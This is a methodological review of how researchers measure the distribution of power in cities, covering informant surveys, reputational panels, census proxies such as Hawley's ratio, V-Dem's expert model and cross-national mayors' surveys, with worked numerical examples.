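| Informants per city | Reliability | Share of variation that reflects real power |
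|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Adding informants of the same kind would bring reliability close to 1, but a third of the differences between cities would still come from the newspapers. The researcher could not detect this from the informants' agreement, which looks the same whether it comes from shared knowledge or a shared mistake. Choosing informants who depend on different sources, or checking some answers against council minutes or letters, helps more than adding similar informants.

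### One official speaking for each of 523 places

Large surveys often have only one informant per city. *The Continued Evolution of Urban Regime Theory* (Blackmond, 2014) describes who made economic development policy in 523 American places. It uses a 2004 survey by the International City/County Management Association, which provides data and training to local governments. The association sent the questionnaire to local administrators and received 726 replies, a response rate of 19.6 percent. Blackmond removed 89 replies from counties and 114 with missing answers. Of the 523 places left, 411 were cities and 112 were towns, villages, townships or boroughs. About half had fewer than 25,000 residents, so most would have been too small for Clark's sample.

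Each official reported which of 16 kinds of organization, such as a chamber of commerce or a citizen advisory board, took part in developing the local strategy. Officials also reported who had primary responsibility for development. Blackmond then grouped places with similar answers. She measured the similarity of two places as the number of kinds of organization reported in both, divided by the number reported in either.

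This produced three types of network: municipal networks centred on the city government, networks led by local government and the chamber of commerce, and broad partnerships with many public and private members. The type of network was related to the use of 16 of the 44 development policies in the survey. In models that controlled for other characteristics of the place, it predicted the use of only six, and Blackmond concluded that it was generally not a strong predictor.

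Even those relationships may partly reflect how officials filled in the form. If an official ticked at least one organization, Blackmond treated the unticked ones as not participating. Two identical cities could each have 10 participating organizations and 20 development policies. If a careful official in the first ticked 90 percent of the boxes that apply, and a hurried official in the second ticked half, the first city would appear to have 9 organizations and 18 policies, and the second 5 and 10. Across hundreds of cities, differences in care alone would make cities with larger networks appear to use more policies.

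Blackmond acknowledges that the networks are those city officials perceived, and that other participants might have described them differently. A mayor's office that dominates development policy may sincerely believe it consults everyone. With only one reply per city, the study cannot measure how well informants agree. Surveying the head of the chamber of commerce in a random 50 of the 523 cities would provide an estimate at modest cost, and would also show whether the chamber agreed that it had taken part.

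### How V-Dem handles disagreement among experts

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate political conditions in countries. Like Clark, it has to combine the judgments of a few informants in each of many places, though it studies countries rather than power in cities. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project aims for at least five experts for every question about each country and year. Because few experts can answer questions on every subject, it has used an average of 38 per country.

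Clark interviewed mayors and party chairmen because they took part in decisions, whereas V-Dem disqualifies people with close ties to parties or senior officials. About 85 percent of V-Dem's experts are academics. Participants know about private meetings that outside experts may not, but they have more reason to exaggerate their own part or hide an ally's. A city survey could use both groups and check whether their answers differ in a consistent direction.

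V-Dem experts choose from categories, such as whether the authorities "somewhat" or "mostly" respect freedom from political killings. Two experts who see a country in exactly the same way can choose different categories because one applies stricter standards. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, therefore reject a simple average. Their model estimates the country's true position, z, together with each expert's standards and typical error:

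probability of choosing category k = F((upper threshold − z) ÷ σ) − F((lower threshold − z) ÷ σ)

The thresholds are the points on an underlying scale where that expert's category k begins and ends. F is the cumulative probability of a bell curve, and σ is the typical size of the expert's error. Suppose z is 0.5 and an expert's "mostly" runs from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, the expert will choose "mostly" about 68 percent of the time. If σ is 2, the expert will choose it only 20 percent of the time, so the rating gives little information about the country and has less effect on the estimate.

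To tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or a bad country, the researchers need experts from different countries to rate the same cases. About 600 V-Dem experts have rated at least one additional country over a long period. The project also asks experts to rate vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that require no knowledge of a real one. If an expert rates an imaginary country lower than most others do, the model can adjust that expert's ratings of real countries to account for stricter standards.

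Where there are few of these links, the estimates stay close to the average rating, and Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model won't correct for differences in standards there. Like all methods that infer accuracy from agreement, the model will also treat one of a country's five experts as unreliable if the other four share a mistaken view.

The researchers' model treats a period in which no expert changes a rating as one observation, a precaution that would be useful in city studies. Experts often give a stable country the same rating for decades, and counting every year separately would make them seem to agree dozens of times. Similarly, if eleven informants say that the mayor dominated urban renewal in 1965, 1966 and 1967, each may be repeating one judgment three times.

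Vignettes would be easy to add to a survey like Clark's. When informants describe only their own city, a researcher can't tell whether those in Pittsburgh use the word "influential" more generously than those in Pasadena. Asking all of them to judge the same invented city would help show whether they do.

### What do the methods cost?

Most of the recorded evidence on cost is about how many people the researchers questioned.

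| Approach | Place | People questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Positional list | A city with good public directories | None needed |
| Reputational panel | Atlanta (Hunter) | 14 judges and 27 leaders for the main list |
| Reputational panel | Riverview, Ohio (Given and Mitchell) | 9 judges and 18 people they named |
| Reputational panel | Newtown, Ohio (Given and Mitchell) | 8 judges and 26 people they named |
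| Informant survey | Each of 51 cities (Clark) | 8 to 11 informants |
| Study of one dispute | East Side, Texas (Guseman and Hall) | 70 residents and 20 activists |
| Questionnaire | Each of 523 places (Blackmond) | 1 official |

No comparable figures exist for money or days of fieldwork under any of these approaches, so any price per city would be a guess. The number of interviews is an imperfect substitute, because an hour with a bank president may take weeks to arrange. It also leaves out time in archives, which is probably a large part of the work of reconstructing decisions.

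A positional list can require fieldwork too, since no directory would list all of a neighbourhood's churches and organizations. Guseman and Hall recommend a neighbourhood version that includes an inventory of churches, including small ones in former shops, and a survey asking residents about the organizations they had belonged to in the past five years.

Practitioners' claims that a method is cheap are weaker evidence than these counts. A guide from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, calls key informant interviews "inexpensive and simple to conduct". But this refers to loosely structured conversations about a few questions, and the guide advises against them when a project needs quantitative data. A comparative survey takes more preparation because researchers have to ask every informant the same questions and code the answers consistently.

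The interview counts still give a rough idea of scale. Clark's design needed between 408 and 561 interviews for 51 cities. A reputational study as large as Newtown's in each city would need up to 1,734. Interviewing 20 activists on each of four issues in each city would take 4,080, though fewer if the same people were active on several issues.

With a fixed budget, researchers also have to choose between more informants and more cities. For example, 561 interviews could cover 51 cities with eleven informants each, or 187 cities with three each. Suppose the true correlation between decentralization and spending is 0.40, and the spending figures contain no error. Because unreliable scores weaken correlations, the observed correlation should be about 0.36 with eleven informants and 0.30 with three. But the threshold for statistical significance is only 0.14 with 187 cities, compared with 0.28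 with 51, so the survey of 187 cities has a much better chance of detecting the relationship.

Travel and preparation reduce that advantage. If starting work in a new city costs as much as ten interviews, the budget for 51 cities with eleven informants each would pay for only 82 cities with three each, and the two designs would be about equally good at detecting the relationship. The 51-city survey would also give a much more reliable score for each city, which matters if anyone plans to use the results to judge a particular city's government.

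## Census and policy statistics as correlates of power and stand-ins for it

Census figures cost far less than interviews and cover every American city. If one of them correlated closely with the distribution of power, a researcher could use it to compare hundreds of cities without interviewing anyone. Researchers call a statistic used this way a proxy because it replaces a direct measure.

To choose a sensible proxy for the concentration of power, researchers first need to know which characteristics of a city correlate with it. Several looked for these correlates in community studies that others had already published.

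### How a case study becomes a row of data

John Walton's 1966 review covered 33 studies of 55 communities, according to Given and Mitchell. Gilbert (1967) drew on 166 communities in *Some trends in community politics*, and Michael Aiken coded 31 in *Community Power and Community Mobilization*. The three pools almost certainly overlap, since all came from American community studies of roughly the same period, so agreement between the reviews is weaker support than agreement between separate samples.

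A case study is a narrative, so a coder has to convert it into categories by answering a fixed list of questions, such as whether the same people prevailed on most issues. Aiken sorted communities into four types: pyramidal, where one group leads on most issues; factional, where lasting groups compete; coalitional, where alliances change with the issue; and amorphous, where there is no persistent pattern.

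A scale of how widely power is spread, like Aiken's, requires ranking types such as "amorphous", and the right order isn't obvious. That label could describe a town where many people share power or one where hardly anybody is trying to do anything.

Two coders working independently can show how clear the categories are, if their agreement is corrected for chance. Suppose they sort 50 studies into "concentrated" and "dispersed" and agree on 40. If each coder puts half the studies in each category, chance alone would produce 25 agreements. The other 15 are 60 percent of the 25 further agreements that were possible. If each coder calls 40 of the 50 studies dispersed, chance would produce 34 agreements, and the other 6 are 38 percent of the 16 further agreements that were possible.

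Even if coders agreed perfectly, the original researcher's mistakes would remain. The 55 communities in Walton's review also provide less evidence than 55 separate studies would, because each study covered 1.7 communities on average, and a researcher who exaggerated the influence of business in one town probably did the same in the others.

The dates of the statistics are another difficulty. The archived data, which Gilbert (2008) describes in *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964*, include median incomes for 1950 and 1960, but some of the studies are from the 1920s. Relating those incomes to power in the earliest studies would compare a town's leaders with its economy a generation later.

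### Did the town or the method produce the result?

Walton, quoted by Rice, wrote that a researcher's discipline tends to determine the method, which tends to determine the image of power. A correlate found in case studies may therefore reflect who studied which towns. The table shows how many studies found concentrated power in an invented example where researchers used the reputational method mostly in small towns and the decisional method mostly in cities.

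| Place | Reputational studies | Decisional studies | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small towns | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Cities | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The size of the place had no effect on the findings. Power appears much more concentrated in small towns in the last column, but the difference disappears when we compare only studies that used the same method.

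Gilbert recorded the information needed for such a comparison, including each study's main techniques, its model of power and the number of issues it covered. The data also include the researchers' universities and their motives for doing the research.

In the example, however, the comparison depends on five decisional studies of small towns and five reputational studies of cities, so one different result in either group would change that group's rate by 20 percentage points. Controlling for method can also remove a real difference. If researchers chose the reputational method for towns where they had already heard of a ruling clique, the method would be correlated with concentrated power even if it did not bias the findings. Using both methods in at least some of the towns would show how much the method itself affects the findings.

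### Which characteristics go with concentrated power?

James Larry Lyon's thesis, *Community structure and leadership structure*, partly replicated two analyses, one by Clark and the other by Michael Grimes, Charles Bonjean and Robert Lineberry, and confirmed the major findings of both. The table combines Lyon's results with evidence from other studies.

| Characteristic | Direction | Strength | Consistency |
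|---|---|---|---|
| Larger population | More dispersed power | Significant, but a poor predictor | Same direction in Clark's 51 cities and Lyon's 39 communities |
| Reformed government | More centralized power | High correlation in Clark's cities; best predictor in Lyon's | Same direction in both |
| Larger share of managers, officials and proprietors | More concentrated power | Weak | Opposite to what Amos Hawley had assumed |
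| Absentee ownership | Managers less prominent in Ypsilanti, but prominent in Bigtown | Case studies only | No consistent direction |

Absentee ownership is hard to interpret because, as in Ypsilanti, managers may withdraw from civic life while their company keeps its influence. Walton argued in 1968 that leadership becomes more competitive as a community grows more dependent on outside institutions. That is plausible where an outside institution gives local people a new source of support, as a national party or union might, but less so for a town that depends on a single outside employer.

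Aiken and Alford argued that an economy with many industries should have more groups able to act independently. They added that unions, churches, ethnic organizations and neighbourhoods can be separate sources of power even when the same people belong to all four. A census can count Irish Catholics who work in factories, but it can't show how many separate organizations they have.

The reform result includes part of the evidence on political parties, because reformers removed party labels from local ballots. But the type of ballot doesn't show whether parties compete. One party may win every election in a city with partisan ballots, and two parties may quietly support rival candidates in a city with nonpartisan ones. The closeness of elections is a better measure of competition.

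The size result does not establish the direction of causation. A larger population may produce more independent organizations, but power may also affect population. In Harvey Molotch's "growth machine" model, which Lyon and three colleagues tested in 1981, local business interests use their influence to bring about growth. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to measure power before the growth they want to explain.

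A single scale from concentrated to dispersed power also hides some differences. Five leaders who agree on everything and five who constantly fight would both count as a small elite. In 1976 Grimes, Bonjean, Lyon and Lineberry published an analysis that treated leadership as having several dimensions, which should make such differences easier to see.

### City size and age as stand-ins for organized groups

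Aiken and Alford thought a city's capacity to act depended on how many centers of power it had and how many "interfaces" linked them. Interfaces are connections built through past exchanges, such as support in an earlier campaign. They can last for years without use, so a survey of current contacts would miss some of them.

In one of Aiken and Alford's examples, two cities each have ten centers of power and therefore 45 possible pairs. In the first city, 35 of the pairs have interfaces, compared with only 15 in the second. A zoning dispute involving four of the ten centers contains six pairs. On average, 4.7 of those pairs will already know how to deal with each other in the first city, compared with 2 in the second. Aiken and Alford expected centers in the first city to find allies and anticipate opponents more easily.

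The study had no direct count of centers or interfaces, so it used a city's population as a stand-in for the number of centers and its age, measured by the census year in which it reached 10,000 people, as a stand-in for the interfaces. Across 676 cities, federal poverty money per resident had a correlation of 0.48 with age and 0.37 with size, using logarithms for the money and for population. Together, age and size accounted for about 25 percent of the variation.

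Aiken and Alford then checked whether other characteristics could explain this. Measures of need, social diversity, bureaucracy and political structure accounted for 33.3 percent of the variation, and adding age and size raised the figure to 38.0 percent. They attributed the extra 4.7 points to centers of power and interfaces.

That interpretation is only a guess, because anything else that old, large cities have in common could account for the 4.7 points. Age also correlated with the number of city employees per resident (0.48) and the size of the city council (0.41), so it could equally be a proxy for either. Aiken and Alford wrote that even if the other measures had left nothing for age and size to explain, the process they described might still be at work, captured by those measures. By that reasoning, neither that result nor the one they got could have counted against their proxies.

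They acknowledged that age might mean different things in different periods. Cities that grew in the same period share its technology, immigration and fashions in government. A suburb that reached 10,000 people in 1955 won't necessarily resemble an old industrial port when it reaches the same age.

### Hawley's ratio

In 1963 the sociologist Amos Hawley used the share of managers, proprietors and officials in a city to measure how concentrated power was, then related this measure to success in urban renewal. He took a low share to mean high concentration. If power belongs to the people who manage a city's organizations, fewer managers relative to everyone else means that fewer people share control.

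Two invented cities, Millport and Shopton, have 20,000 workers each. Millport has a steelworks with 12,000 workers, 300 of them managers, and small firms with 8,000 workers, 900 of them owners or managers. Owners and managers therefore make up 1,200 of its 20,000 workers, or 6 percent. Shopton has only small firms, with the same proportion of owners and managers as Millport's small firms, so its ratio is about 11 percent. On Hawley's measure, the lower ratio correctly identifies Millport as the city where one organization controls much of the economy.

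Hawley found that cities with low ratios were more likely to have reached the execution stage of an urban renewal program. He concluded that concentrated power helped a city carry out a collective project.

One problem with the ratio is that it counts the owner of a corner shop as much as the head of the steelworks. Another is that the census records people where they live. If the steelworks managers move to a suburb, Millport's ratio falls to 900 ÷ 19,700, or 4.6 percent, though nobody's authority has changed. The suburb's ratio rises, so by Hawley's measure its power becomes more dispersed.

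The choice of denominator also affects the ratio. Aiken and Alford describe it as a share of the total population, while *The Ecological Approach in Measuring Community Power Concentration* (1973) describes it as a share of the labor force. Two cities with 1,000 managers and 20,000 residents each would both have a ratio of 5 percent on the first definition. If their labor forces were 8,000 and 10,000, their ratios on the second would be 12.5 and 10 percent.

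### Three objections to Hawley's conclusion

Bruce Straits re-examined Hawley's subject in a 1965 article on the adoption and implementation of urban renewal. A count of cities that reached the execution stage combines these two steps. For example, if 60 of 100 cities with low ratios and 30 of 100 with high ratios start a program, and half the programs in each group reach execution, the totals are 30 and 15. Cities with low ratios look twice as successful, though they were no better at carrying out the programs they started.

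Aiken and Alford accepted Hawley's data but drew the opposite conclusion. Cities with low ratios tended to be older, industrial and northeastern, with mayors instead of city managers. Aiken and Alford theorized that such cities had many centers of power, so they read a low ratio as a sign of dispersed power. That would make Hawley's result consistent with Clark's finding that decentralized cities spent more. But low-ratio cities also tended to have large plants, which fits Hawley's reading at least as well.

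Aiken and Alford also made Hawley's finding look more isolated than it was. They called his study the only apparent exception to research that linked dispersed power with more action. But they also reported that Robert Crain and Donald Rosenthal had found that high-status populations had more power relative to their local governments, which led to controversy, decentralized decisions and a tendency toward inaction. High-status cities presumably have many managers and proprietors, so Hawley would have expected a similar result.

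The third objection came from a direct test of the ratio. *The Ecological Approach in Measuring Community Power Concentration* calculated it for three groups of communities where earlier researchers had studied power by the reputational or decisional method. Hawley's assumption implied that the ratio would be lower where power was concentrated, but it was higher. The article concluded that the ratio was not a valid measure of how power was distributed, and suggested that it might be related to a community's class structure and type of political organization.

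This is the strongest evidence against Hawley, although the earlier studies were imperfect. Random mistakes in them would make the relationship look weaker but wouldn't normally reverse it. A shared bias could reverse it, for example if reputational researchers had mostly chosen towns with many small businesses.

The test supports Aiken and Alford's view of the direction of the relationship. But the ratio accounted for only a small part of the differences in concentration, so reversing Hawley's scale would still misrank many cities.

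### A correlate can still misclassify a third of cities

A statistic used as a proxy for power has to be right about particular cities, but a correlation shows only a tendency across many. Suppose a made-up statistic correlates at 0.5 with concentrated power, which is stronger than most correlations in this field. Both measures follow a bell curve, and a researcher divides 300 cities at the midpoint of each.

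| Actual power | Proxy indicates concentrated | Proxy indicates dispersed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Dispersed | 50 | 100 | 150 |

A relationship this strong would almost never arise by chance in 300 cities, but the proxy still misclassifies about 100 of them. Tossing a coin would misclassify about 150, so the proxy removes only a third of the errors. It would need a correlation of about 0.95 to misclassify no more than one city in ten.

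The proxy is even less reliable for finding extreme cases. If a reformer uses it to pick the 30 cities where power is most concentrated, only about 10 of them will actually be in the top 30.

The errors may also follow a pattern. Suppose many of the 50 cities that the proxy misclassifies as dispersed are industrial cities whose managers live elsewhere and which spend heavily on renewal because their housing is old. A comparison based on the proxy would then link dispersed power with high spending, even if the actual distribution of power had no effect on spending. Adding more cities wouldn't help, because the larger sample would contain the same pattern of errors.

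A proxy with known errors can still be useful. A researcher could interview informants in 60 of the 300 cities, chosen at random, and see how often the proxy is wrong in large and small places, or in suburbs and central cities. It might be accurate enough to keep for one group but not for another. The researcher could also use the proxy to choose where to interview, so that the sample includes cities at both ends of its range.

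Researchers have to repeat this check after a few decades. If chain stores replace independent shops, the share of proprietors will fall in almost every city, even if no one has gained or lost influence over local government.

### Policy outputs cannot be both the measure and the effect

Federal grants and local spending are as easy to collect as census figures, so researchers may be tempted to use them as proxies for power too. Someone who used federal money as a proxy for dispersed power and split cities at the midpoint would misclassify 36 to 45 of every 100, given Aiken's correlations of 0.16 to 0.43 and again assuming bell curves.

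Using outputs this way also makes it impossible to test whether power affects them. If a city counts as decentralized because it obtained a large grant, then "decentralized cities obtain large grants" is true by definition. The problem remains even if the grant is only part of the measure. Suppose a researcher gives equal weight to a survey of local leaders and to spending, and the two are uncorrelated. The combined score will still correlate at 0.71 with spending, because spending is half of it.

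Case studies can have the same problem, though it is harder to see. As with Clark's urban renewal question, a large program attracts more groups, so a coder may classify power as dispersed partly because the program was large. If a second researcher then finds that dispersed power goes with large programs, the classification itself produced some of that relationship. Coding power from the other issues in each study would reduce the risk.

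Researchers can use policy outputs as evidence of who benefits from a city's decisions, as Domhoff does, as long as they don't then present the same benefits as a consequence of power.

The dispute over Hawley's ratio shows why the measure of power has to be separate from the outcome. Hawley thought concentrated power helped urban renewal, while Aiken and Alford thought dispersed power did, and each side could explain why cities with low ratios had more renewal. Researchers could learn what a low ratio meant only by comparing the ratio with the results of other methods in communities where power had been studied, not by collecting more data on urban renewal.

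## The same instruments in several countries

Clark's 51 cities all had the same constitution, the same two national parties and much the same business culture, so a survey of them can't show how much these shared conditions affect who has power in a city. To find out, researchers had to use the same instrument in more than one country, as Melbeck did with networks in Altneustadt and Towertown. But results may differ between countries because power is distributed differently or only because the instrument works differently.

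### Seattle and Bristol

Delbert Miller, who had studied Seattle's reputed leaders, did a matching study in Bristol, England. Both cities were ports with varied economies and between 400,000 and 500,000 people. To make the panels comparable, Miller collected leaders' names from the same sectors in each city, including business, labour, government, religion and education. People with broad knowledge of the city then chose the most influential of these leaders, whose own choices identified 12 "key influentials."

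Miller reported in 1958 that business leaders were 8 of the 12 key influentials in Seattle but 3 of the 12 in Bristol. Bristol's list also included party politicians, a bishop and university leaders.

He offered two explanations. The first was that business had less prestige relative to the professions and the universities in England than in the United States. The second was that the city councils differed. Seattle's had nine members, none of them among the city's top influentials, while Bristol's had 112 members and committees that took up local issues early.

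Both explanations are plausible, and data from one city in each country can't separate them. If prestige matters most, business leaders should be scarce on reputational lists throughout England. If the council matters most, they should also be scarce in American cities with strong councils. The lists are also short, and randomly dividing the 11 business leaders and 13 other people into two lists of 12 would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

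In *International Community Power Structures* (1970), Miller added Córdoba in Argentina and Lima in Peru. This tested the method in more varied conditions, but still with only one city per country. Matching panels by sector also becomes harder, because the armed forces took over the national government in both countries during the 1960s. A list of sectors that suits Seattle could leave out some of the most powerful people in Lima.

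### Six cities near the Mexican border

William Form and William D'Antonio compared El Paso, Texas, with Ciudad Juárez, which faces it across the Rio Grande. The two cities depended on the same border trade but had different national governments and party systems. The research led to D'Antonio's 1958 thesis, *National Images of Business and Political Elites in Two Border Cities*, and a 1965 book, *Influentials in Two Border Cities*. Form and D'Antonio reported in a 1959 article that neither city had a single united elite, though business and political leaders were more divided in Juárez.

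A related project used one reputational instrument in four American and two Mexican cities. Erickson describes the procedure in *The Reputational Technique in a Cross-Community Perspective*. Informants first listed people who could start, block or help settle issues of concern to the whole community. Interviewers then asked people on the resulting list to choose the ten most influential. Earlier in the same interview, they had asked whom each person would choose to decide on a major hospital project.

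If a reputation for general influence carries over to particular subjects, the two questions should produce many of the same names. The table shows how many people ranked near the top on both.

| City | Top names, general influence | Top names, hospital project | On both | Share of general list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 11 | 10 | 9 | 82% | 2.9 |
| El Paso | 11 | 11 | 6 | 55% | 1.3 |
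| Tucson | 10 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.9 |
| Las Cruces | 10 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Ciudad Juárez | 12 | 13 | 7 | 58% | 1.7 |
| Tijuana | 11 | 13 | 8 | 73% | 1.8 |

The overlap is well above chance in every city. Erickson concluded that general influence extends to many subjects, but the hospital question is a weak test of that. It asked for leaders "whom nearly everyone would accept," which may favour respected people over those who usually get their way. The same respondents also answered both questions within an hour or two, and nobody checked their choices against a real decision about a hospital.

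The table also shows how misleading a comparison of one city per country can be. Overlap was much higher in Tijuana than in Tucson, but much lower in Juárez than in San Diego. The combined figures are close, at 60 percent for the four American cities and 65 percent for the two Mexican ones.

The jobs of influential people follow a similar pattern. The share in executive or directive positions ranged from 45 percent in Las Cruces to 89 percent in San Diego, with Tijuana (55 percent) and Juárez (63 percent) in between. Business was the leading occupation among influentials in all six cities, although Erickson had expected government to be equally prominent in Mexico. *Institutional and Occupational Representations in Eleven Community Influence Systems* (D'Antonio, Form and colleagues, 1961) compared cities from this region with Miller's, and on this evidence Bristol looks more unusual than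 Seattle.

### How stable were reputations in El Paso?

Form and D'Antonio began their fieldwork in El Paso in 1954–55, so they could check whether the same people still had a reputation for influence in 1958. In the first survey, they asked about business separately from government and politics. This produced 51 business influentials and 30 political ones, with 11 people on both lists, for a total of 70 people. In 1958 they asked about general influence and got 48 names, 40 of them from the earlier lists. Those 40 were 83 percent of the 1958 list but 57 percent of the original 70.

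Erickson then correlated the number of mentions each person received on the two occasions. Votes for general influence in 1958 had a correlation of 0.58 with earlier mentions in business and 0.30 with earlier mentions in politics. Together, the two earlier measures accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in the 1958 votes. Of the 11 people with the most votes in 1958, 7 had been among the top 12 in 1954–55, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

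These correlations are imprecise because they cover only 34 people. The 0.58 is compatible with true values from about 0.30 to 0.77, and the 0.30 with values from slightly below zero to 0.58. Erickson left out another 45 people, who had retired from public life or had not received mentions on both occasions. That could make reputations look more stable than they were, since a leader whom everyone had forgotten by 1958 would be the clearest sign of instability. But few prominent people disappeared. Among those who dropped out after appearing on only one of the earlier lists, only two had received more than seven mentions, and one of them was a county judge who had lost an election.

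The way the researchers drew up the second list is a larger problem. Informants compiled new lists in the other American cities and Tijuana, but in El Paso and Juárez a few people who had been good informants in the first study updated the old ones. The people interviewed in El Paso in 1958 could add names, but they were choosing from a list that already favoured the leaders of 1954–55. The change in the questions probably had the opposite effect, because a person can be a leading businessman without having much general influence. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

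Reputations in business and in politics were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10 among the 34 people and 0.03 among all 70. Both contributed to the 1958 votes, which Erickson took as support for the idea of general influence. But the figures fit at least as well with two separate reputations that respondents added together when asked about influence in general. The evidence for separate reputations is also limited, because the study counted only people on at least one list. Leaving out everyone with neither reputation makes the two look less related than they would be in the whole city.

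D'Antonio and Erickson published a defence of the technique in 1962. According to Rice, they argued that it seemed to measure general community influence and that its critics had not proven their case empirically. They also claimed that it was highly reliable, which is stronger than the El Paso results support. Reputations there were moderately stable over three or four years, but the results don't distinguish real change from survey error.

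### From a few cities to thousands of officials

*Values and the Active Community* (1971) reported a study of local leaders in India, Poland, the United States and Yugoslavia, with about 30 communities in each country. The researchers asked whether leaders' values helped explain how active their communities were. With this many communities, they could look for a relationship within each country and then check whether it held in all four, which was not possible with Miller's four cities.

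In the early 1980s, Terry Clark began the Fiscal Austerity and Urban Innovation project, which surveyed officials in American cities of more than 25,000 people. Research teams in many other countries adapted the questionnaire. It asked officials what various groups wanted the city to spend, how active each group was and how often the city responded favourably. Unlike Clark's 1968 count of participants, the answers can distinguish groups that campaign constantly from those that usually get the spending they want. But the answers are officials' opinions, and a mayor may not want to admit that a business group gets its way.

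European researchers later surveyed several kinds of local officials. *Analyzing governance through local leaders' perceptions* (Magnier, 2018) reviews about 20 years of this work.

| People surveyed | Period | Replies in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal chief executives | 1995–97 | 3,824 |
| Mayors | 2002–04 | 2,711 |
| Municipal councillors | 2007–08 | 11,815 |
| Councillors in counties, provinces and similar bodies | 2012–13 | 5,285 |
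| Mayors | 2014–16 | 2,623 |

The questionnaire for the last of these surveys, the University of Florence's *Political Leaders in European Cities (second round)*, is the most similar to the older reputational studies. Mayors rate the influence of 18 kinds of actor over the activities of the local authority, from 1 (none) to 5 (high), "independently from the formal procedures." The actors include the mayor, party leaders, heads of department, journalists, local businessmen and the church. Ratings of people inside the town hall differed with the form of government, for example between countries with strong mayors and those where committees or professional managers have more authority.

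The number of replies varied greatly by country. In the first survey of mayors, 636 of the 2,711 replies came from Germany and 20 from Ireland. Bäck, Heinelt and Magnier (2006), in *The European Mayor*, gave more weight to replies from countries with low response rates, so that the results would describe all mayors in the 17 countries. Weighting can't correct for differences between mayors who replied and those who didn't. In England the number of replies fell from 123 to 43 between the two surveys, so an apparent change in English mayors' views could reflect only a change in who replied.

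*Governance in Europe* describes a more recent survey of people involved in local governance, which compares policy fields as well as countries. It covers politicians, officials and "societal actors" such as chambers of commerce. This addresses two weaknesses of the mayors' question, which relies on one informant and asks about influence without specifying a policy field.

Eurocities, a network of large European cities, runs a regular survey of mayors that is separate from the academic surveys. Its *Survey of European mayors* (2026) covers 88 mayors in 27 countries and asks about challenges, priorities and achievements. A mayor's priorities don't show who influences the city. In 2026, strengthening democracy and services for citizens entered the mayors' top five priorities, up from seventh place in 2025 and ninth in 2024. The survey averages about three mayors per country, so a different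 group of respondents could account for some of that rise. When Eurocities compared five countries in its 2025 results, it warned that the samples were too limited to be fully representative.

### The same question can measure different things

A question is equivalent across countries if the same situation would lead to the same answer in each. A good translation doesn't guarantee this. In an invented example, a supermarket owner in each of three towns wants permission to build on a park and gets it. Each mayor then rates the influence of "local businessmen" over the local authority.

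In the first town, voters elect a powerful mayor. The owner persuades her directly, and she gives local businessmen a 4. In the second, the national government appoints the mayor, as it does in the Netherlands, and the council decides how land is used. The owner deals with party leaders on the council, so the mayor sees little of this and gives a 2. In the third, the council is weak and a ministry approves large buildings. The owner's national trade association persuades the ministry. The mayor accurately gives a 1, because local businessmen had no influence over the local authority.

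Business got what it wanted in all three towns, but a table of average ratings would show it as strong in the first country and weak in the third. Comparisons within a country would be safer. If every mayor in the third country understands the question the same way, local businessmen probably have more influence in a town rated 3 than in a town rated 1.

Researchers can reduce the problem by grouping countries with similar systems. Bäck and colleagues' book discusses a common distinction between northern and southern Europe. In the north, local governments have many functions and considerable legal discretion, but local politicians have little access to central government. In the south, it is the other way round. A southern mayor who rates ministers as highly influential may be describing a useful ally, while a northern mayor who gives the same rating may be complaining about interference.

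Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune, who worked on the four-nation study, proposed a more exact method in the 1960s. Researchers begin with a few questions that they expect to mean the same thing everywhere, such as how often a council changed a plan after businesses objected. They then add questions suited to each country, such as questions about contacts with party leaders in one country and with ministries in another. They keep one of these added questions only if its answers correlate with answers to the common questions in that country. The resulting scales contain different questions but should measure the same thing. The method works only if the common questions are equivalent across countries, which correlations within one country can't prove.

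Questions borrowed from a study of Ypsilanti worked badly in the Philippines. In *The Search for Community Leadership in Morong, Rizal*, Angeles modified the questions Schulze had used in Ypsilanti and put them to 276 residents of a town near Manila. At first respondents didn't know whom to name, and they found it hard to imagine the situations the questions described. They eventually named 270 people, 118 of them only once. Many of those named were relatives, friends or neighbours.

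Angeles suggested that residents might not know who the leaders were. They might instead have named the people they would ask to approach someone in authority for them. If so, the question measured access to a go-between more than power. But Angeles asked ordinary residents, whereas Schulze had begun with the heads of associations. Residents of Ypsilanti might also have named their neighbours if asked, so the study can't show how much of the difficulty was due to the country.

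Small differences between versions of a questionnaire can make answers harder to compare across countries. The second survey of mayors asked about political conflict on a scale from 0 to 10, but the German and Hungarian versions began at 1, so the researchers had to convert those answers. Differences in what mayors mean by "influence" are harder to find than an error like this, though vignettes like those in V-Dem's expert surveys could reveal some of them.

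### What questionnaires gained and lost

Erickson's team interviewed 22 to 42 people in each city, usually for about an hour and a half. Thirty such interviews take 45 hours of respondents' time. The European questionnaire takes a mayor about half an hour, so it could cover 90 municipalities in the same time. The shorter questionnaire lets researchers study many towns in each country and see whether differences between countries are larger than differences within them.

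The questionnaire is also the same in every town. The border researchers had to use a different procedure in two of their six cities because they already had lists of leaders there. A fixed list of 18 actors avoids this problem and can be reused ten years later with few changes.

But the mayors' survey collects no names. A mayor's rating of 4 for "local businessmen" could mean one factory owner whom nobody dares to oppose or forty shopkeepers who attend every council meeting, so the same rating could describe centralized or dispersed power. Without names, researchers also can't calculate the overlap between methods or check ten years later whether the same people are still influential.

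Like Blackmond's survey, this one has a single informant in each town. Its informants rate their own influence along with everyone else's. A mayor who wants to seem in charge may give himself a 5 and the party leaders a 2, while the party leaders would reverse the scores.

Large surveys could include short field studies to recover some of what they lost. If researchers chose five towns at random in each of six countries and spent 45 hours on interviews in each town, the interviews would take 1,350 hours, about as much time as 2,623 mayors spent in total on the second survey. If mayors in one country consistently gave business lower ratings than the field studies supported, researchers would know not to take that country's average at face value.

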